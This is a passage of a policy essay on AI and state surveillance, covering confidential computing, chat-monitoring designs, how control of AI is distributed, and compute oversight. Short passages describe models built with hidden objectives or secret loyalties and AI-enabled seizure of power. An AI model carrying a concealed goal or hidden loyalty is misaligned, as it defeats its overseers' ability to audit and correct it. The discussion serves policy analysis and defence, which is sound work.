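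A reporting duty could also lead US courts to throw out evidence. The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally apply when a company searches its own servers for its own reasons, but if the government required the search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. Publishing the criteria and counts, as the Canadian bill proposes, avoids that problem and would let outsiders judge whether the police receive too many reports or too few.

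### The push for wider sharing with federal agencies

Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI groups have spent months lobbying the US government to classify AI as "critical infrastructure", like dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. He writes that this would let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information with each other about US citizens. His unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI.

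The proponents give a different reason. ARI, the advocacy group that also supports a warrant rule for Section 702, argued in August 2026 that almost every other critical sector now depends on AI, so an attack on AI systems could affect all of them. The government already exchanges warnings about hackers with electricity companies and banks, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan proposed a centre to do the same for AI. Software outages at airlines and banks in November made the argument more persuasive, although Boguslaw considers that support superficial.

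There is a good case for sharing technical warnings, and a list of malicious web addresses need not identify any user. The new status would not by itself repeal the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars a company from volunteering conversations to the government except in emergencies and a few other cases. The danger is that, if the rules define a threat broadly, a company worried about its data centres could pass on the names of people who organise protests against them. No warrant rule covers what its security guards observe. Rules limited to technical data, with names removed unless someone has threatened violence, would meet the industry's stated need.

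The government can also obtain reports by bargaining. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to "report any malicious activity to the US government", according to a letter that DW describes. A developer's reports after such an agreement are hard to call entirely voluntary.

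### Keeping less, or nothing

A developer can't hand over conversations it doesn't have, and the simplest way to keep it from having them is to run the model on the user's own device. The main constraint is memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can spare, while a trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes at the same precision. A model on a phone can therefore summarise a letter privately but can't match a frontier model at planning a legal defence. Police can still search the phone, and if the model looks something up on the web, it sends the query to somebody else.

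A business can instead sign a contract under which the developer retains nothing once the model has answered. These terms protected customers in the New York Times case, where the order exempted them. But the developer's servers still read every prompt, so the customer has to trust the developer to discard them, and a court could order it to start keeping them. The contracts also usually have exceptions, such as for suspected child abuse images. The customer often keeps its own copy, and Anthropic encourages agencies to go to the customer for data where they can, so the police may ask an employer for an employee's conversations.

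### How Apple's private cloud works

Confidential computing tries to replace that trust with hardware. The model runs in protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-documented consumer version:

1. The phone asks for proof of which software each server is running. A security chip in the server signs a short code calculated from that software, a step known as attestation.
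2. The phone looks for the code in a public log, which Apple can add to but cannot secretly edit. If the code isn't there, the phone refuses to send anything to that server.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it.
4. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. A single-use token proves that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it.
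5. The server answers and discards the request. It has no remote login through which Apple's staff could look at users' data, and it throws away the key to its temporary storage whenever it restarts.
6. Apple publishes the software within 90 days so that researchers can look for flaws, and pays up to $1 million for the most serious ones.

A warrant served on Apple for past requests should therefore produce nothing. The fourth step also makes it difficult to target one person. An official who controlled a single server could not route a suspect's requests to it, because the system that distributes requests does not have the senders' identities.

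| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
| Main use | Apple's own AI features | AI features on Pixel phones | Summaries and writing help in WhatsApp |
| Hardware | Apple's chips | Google's TPUs and AMD processors | AMD processors and Nvidia chips |
| Outside checks | Public log and published software | Audit by a security firm | Log held by another company, and audits |

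All three use relays and attestation, but they differ most in what outsiders can check. Apple lets any researcher inspect the software. At its launch in November 2025, Google's system relied more on an audit by the security firm NCC Group, which concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. That exception is the important part for anyone worried about governments, because a court order is addressed to the whole organisation.

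In 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a cheap device to its memory and defeat the protections in Intel and AMD processors. One team extracted the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make a user's phone accept an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD said they had not designed these protections to withstand physical attacks. The teams did not test Apple's servers, which use different chips.

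Such attacks are hard for a criminal, who would have to get into the data centre, but a state can order the owner to let it in. It could also bypass the hardware by making a company change the software on users' phones. In 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain. Public logs would make it harder to hide a change to the servers, but they can't stop a government from demanding one.

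### Detecting a planned attack without reading everyone's chats

Protected hardware that prevents a developer from handing over conversations under a warrant would also have hidden the Tumbler Ridge conversations from OpenAI. A developer that cannot read conversations can't report a planned attack, and may not learn about it until the police find the user's phone. Developers can still train a model on this hardware to refuse to help with an attack, but the refusal would not warn the intended victim.

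| Design | Who could learn of one person's plan | What a state could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, readable chats | Reviewers | Every stored conversation |
| Sealed chats that the system can end | Nobody | Account details |
| Sealed chats with alerts | Reviewers, if the system raises an alert | Conversations that raised an alert |
| Totals only | Nobody | Totals |

The second design is close to a feature OpenAI is introducing. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after repeated endings. An automated check inside protected hardware could do this without telling anyone. It would deny an attacker some help, but the attacker could carry on elsewhere.

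Alerts offer more protection to potential victims. In November 2025 OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that its own staff could not read them, while automated systems would pass only the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. Each false alarm would expose a private conversation to those reviewers. If people held 500 million conversations a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a million, reviewers would read 500 innocent conversations a day, far fewer than a government could demand from an ordinary archive.

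The remaining approach is to look only for patterns across many users. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries, and discards groups with too few people. Analysts see only a description of each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the original mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It has also helped Anthropic find networks of accounts producing spam. However, Clio protects users mainly from Anthropic's analysts, because the original conversations remain on Anthropic's servers, where the government can obtain them with a warrant.

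Google has gone further with a system that sorts encrypted data inside protected hardware and releases only totals. Differential privacy protects those totals, so they can't reveal one person planning an attack. Aggregate methods are better suited to detecting spam, fraud and influence campaigns, which involve many accounts. They can still help a government learn which cities' users ask most about protests, so a developer should also decide which totals it will refuse to calculate.

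Some attackers will avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and a supporter of sealed chats could argue that only innocent people would then be observed. But Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account, so not every attacker will switch. Sealed chats with narrow alerts therefore seem the best compromise for consumer chatbots, if the hardware proves secure. Their weakness is that a government that can't get the archive may press the developer to widen the definition of a grave risk to include drugs, immigration or protest. If the developer published the alert software in a log like Apple's, outsiders could see when it changed the definition and what it added.

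## Deciding whether control should be spread more widely

Refusing to help a government with surveillance limits that surveillance only if the government can't get the same help elsewhere. One proposal is to spread control of advanced AI among more organisations, so that no single organisation can agree on behalf of them all. This also gives the government more organisations to ask, so the effect on surveillance depends on whether an agency needs all of them to agree or only one.

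Suppose that five organisations each have a 50% chance of refusing an abusive request, and that they decide independently. If any one of them can help, as with the Pentagon's competing suppliers, the chance of stopping the request is only about 3%. If all five must approve, it is much higher:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Shared approval can mean that a court and an inspector must both agree to a search. Such rules block some honest requests as well as abusive ones. If five organisations must all agree, and each mistakenly refuses 5% of honest requests, almost a quarter of those requests will fail. Requiring only three of the five to approve would let nearly all the honest requests through, but also half of the abusive ones.

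### Four ways to organise control

| Arrangement | Who could refuse | Whom the state could compel | Way round a refusal | Records of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few private developers | Each developer | The developer or its cloud supplier | Another developer, or an open-weight model | Large archives at each developer |
| One government-led project | Officials and staff | Everyone in the project | Replace whoever refuses | The state may already hold them |
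| Many developers with open-weight models | Only the agency's own staff | Its staff and whoever hosts the model | Download the model | None at the developer, if people use their own hardware |
| Public or shared compute | Whoever allocates computing time | The operator, by law or through its budget | Use the state's own data centres | Accounts and project records at the operator |

The present arrangement is closest to control by a few private developers, and the Pentagon dispute showed how easily an agency can replace one that refuses. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the Pentagon said it signed with eight suppliers to avoid depending on one, which is an ordinary commercial reason. OpenAI and SpaceX already worked with the military, so Anthropic's refusal does not explain all of these suppliers' involvement.

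A government-led project would combine the leading developers' work in one programme. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that a US congressional commission has already called for one. Such a project could help limit surveillance, because a legislature could write a ban into its founding law and agencies would have no equally capable rival developer to turn to. But only officials would be able to refuse a surveillance request, and the government could replace them. There would be no outside company that could refuse by cancelling its contract.

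Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by two of the same authors, offers a tentative guess that a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any mental task a person can) would be worse than several because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very unclear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. In that partnership, an allied government could object to a use of the AI only if the agreement gave it a vote.

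An agency can run open-weight models itself, so nobody outside it can refuse to help. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If every closed developer refused to help, an agency would have to use models about four months behind the best, which matters little for a task like summarising messages.

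Open weights also let people use a model without its developer keeping records of their conversations. If a newspaper runs a model on its own machines, the police have to ask the newspaper for its conversations, so the newspaper knows about the demand and can contest it. People who can't afford the hardware gain less, because they must use a weaker model or rent a server from a company that keeps account records.

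Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models are more secure because they are transparent, according to TechSpot. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it benefits when more organisations adopt them. Inspection also has limits. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid an objective in a model. Auditors who could study the model's training data found the objective, but a team that could only use the model did not. Developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data private.

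Public compute gives people outside the big companies access to data centres. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, which offer publicly funded computing time. In 2022 an international group of researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model. Training it took roughly a fiftieth of the computation used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year.

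Garrido-Merchán bases his proposals on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage fisheries and irrigation systems together. The communities that lasted tended to have clear membership, let members change the rules, and use monitors who answered to the members. A computing centre run this way could vote to refuse a police project. But a police ministry with its own data centre would not need the centre's approval, and a government that funds the centre could threaten to cut its budget. Public compute is therefore better suited to helping universities and auditors test models than to blocking surveillance.

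### If a small group controls the best models

Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse orders. AI could remove this need if leaders replaced their staff with systems loyal only to them, or if a developer secretly built such loyalty into systems that the military later used. A few people could also keep the strongest planning and hacking capabilities to themselves.

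The argument assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in the skills needed to take power. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought such AI would have to be far more capable than the systems that existed then. The danger is greatest when few people have access to such AI, which is why open-weight models look like a remedy.

That remedy may fail when people need it most. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress. A four-month lag would then mean a gap in capability as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. This is one researcher's forecast, but it shows why a small gap today is weak evidence that the gap will stay small.

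They would usually make AI that is good at strategy widely available, but give hacking capabilities first to people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military capabilities. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalties can't compromise all their systems. However, this makes each supplier easier to replace if it refuses a surveillance request. An agency could buy from several suppliers and still limit surveillance by putting the same restrictions in every contract.

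### If the state needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if nobody plots to take it from them. In its account, states serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service, and because police and officials can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work, governments will have less reason to keep people content. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to respond to taxpayers.

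The earlier example of a million files shows how this could affect surveillance. Reading them took 500 analysts a year. If each analyst had an independent 1% chance of exposing an abusive project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 99%. If five people ran a model instead, the chance would be about 5%. There is also some evidence from China, where Xu found that counties provided fewer public goods after they gained digital surveillance systems.

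The full argument requires AI to replace people across most of the economy and the state, not just in reading files. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

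If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the number of developers matters less than the number of people who still work inside the agency, because it could replace its analysts with models from one company or from twenty. A more direct remedy would be to require approval from a human official, with a legal right to refuse, before a search leads to action against someone.

### Several centres of control

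*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time. Those people must also answer for failing to act. The paper favours several partly independent centres of control, each able to do something the others can't. A developer can publish the names of those who can stop a system, a legislature can attach conditions to a budget, and investors can withhold money.

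They propose that governments keep a register of decisions covering every programme that uses frontier AI, including military ones. Officials could classify an entry's contents but not its existence. This would fill a large gap in the US inventory, which leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The proposal works only if these centres are independent and use their powers. In the Pentagon dispute, powers that look separate on paper belonged to the same administration, which was Anthropic's customer and could also damage its other business. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing a costly stop can withdraw or move its work abroad. They also have no good answer for open-weight models, because there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

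The paper's evidence is a list of fifty older checks, from football referees to flight recorders. The list shows that many societies have found ways to let someone say no, but its authors chose the examples, and some of the checks failed badly. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### If dangerous technology spreads

Spreading control could also increase the demand for surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that scientists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would destroy many cities. He hypothesises that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes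 and cooperating with one another.

In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. That is about 38 cents a day, compared with almost $9 a day for the GPS tracker in Bankston and Soltani's estimates.

If an open-weight model could guide almost anyone through making a weapon of mass destruction, its release would strengthen the case for mass surveillance. Open models could then lead to more surveillance than they prevent. This argument depends on there being a weapon that is catastrophic, easy to make and impossible to control by less intrusive means. Bostrom considers it an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He does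 not judge whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its dangers, and told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

The hardest problem is timing, because a government might have only days to act after a dangerous discovery. It would therefore have to build the surveillance system beforehand and leave most of it unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, but leaves open how likely this is to work.

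Accuracy is another problem. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, keeping to even that ratio requires a false-alarm rate of at most one in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the smuggling example.

Bostrom also describes narrower measures. A few monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who do dangerous work. Similarly, a developer could withhold the weights of a model that gives substantial help with weapons and publish the weights of its other models. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers. But they affect far fewer people than universal monitoring, and governments can adopt them without deciding whether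 his hypothesis is true.

### Whether overseeing AI requires watching its users

Regulators can oversee the training of frontier models without reading anyone's conversations, because training needs so much computing power that they can monitor data centres instead. A common threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations. If one H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would take:

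10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years

Someone with a few chips at home is nowhere near this, so regulators can ignore individuals.

| What the regulator monitors | What it learns | What this reveals about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Owner, location and capacity | Almost nothing |
| Sales of data-centre chips | Who owns each chip | Little, unless the register extends to home computers |
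| Very large cloud jobs | The customer and the amount of computation | The identity of a few customers |
| Random checks on chips | Whether a chip seems busy | Nothing |
| Individual use of models | Who asked what | Potentially everything they typed |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains how the random checks could work. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to a chip, which must answer within a set time. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. If 5% of a data centre's chips were secretly in use and always answered late, testing 100 chips at random would catch at least one 99% of the time.

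This separation between companies and individuals may not last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for eight years, a single H100 could achieve a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations in little more than a year. A regulator who still wanted to prevent that result would have to monitor small buyers too. Many governments might reasonably decide that a capability that needed so little computation was no longer worth controlling, unless it was as dangerous as the weapon Bostrom imagines.

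Monitoring compute is also a poor way to detect government surveillance. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 200 billion operations per token. Reading the million files in the earlier example, which came to 50 billion tokens, would take:

(2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 10²² operations

That is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so a regulator could inspect every large data centre in the country and never notice.

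Detecting it requires records of what officials ask their models to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging high-stakes uses and sharing the logs with trusted outsiders. Access would need strict limits, but the logs need not include the public's conversations. A law that made developers log every user, however, would enlarge the archives that police can already demand.

### Choices for a legislator, a developer and a public buyer

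Legislators could require independent approval for broad searches, whichever model an agency uses. Passing such a law would take longer than negotiating a contract, but an agency could not escape it by changing suppliers or downloading an open-weight model. Legislators could also make military funding conditional on a register of AI programmes. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent by Senator Warren's office in July, criticised the Pentagon for releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". With a register, Congress would at least know which programmes to ask about. Compute reporting is reasonable if the law limits it to large data centres and bars regulators from using it to identify ordinary users. Public compute deserves funding mainly because it would let independent researchers test the models that agencies buy.

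Publishing a model's weights gives users more privacy and makes them less dependent on the developer, but it also lets any police force keep a permanent copy. The risk is greatest when no comparable open model exists, because once one does, another release adds little to what agencies can already do. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model closed while it tests for dangerous uses, and publish the weights once comparable open models are available. If it sells to governments, it can also press for every supplier to have the same surveillance restrictions, as OpenAI did.

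A public buyer can run an open-weight model on its own servers or pay for a closed service. Running the model itself keeps citizens' data away from the developer and prevents the developer from suddenly cutting off service. This seems the better choice for a hospital or a benefits office, if an outside inspector can check the logs. A police force or intelligence agency needs a stronger check, because the people it searches for rarely find out. It should either use a supplier that can see enough to refuse a search, or give an independent inspector the power to stop one.
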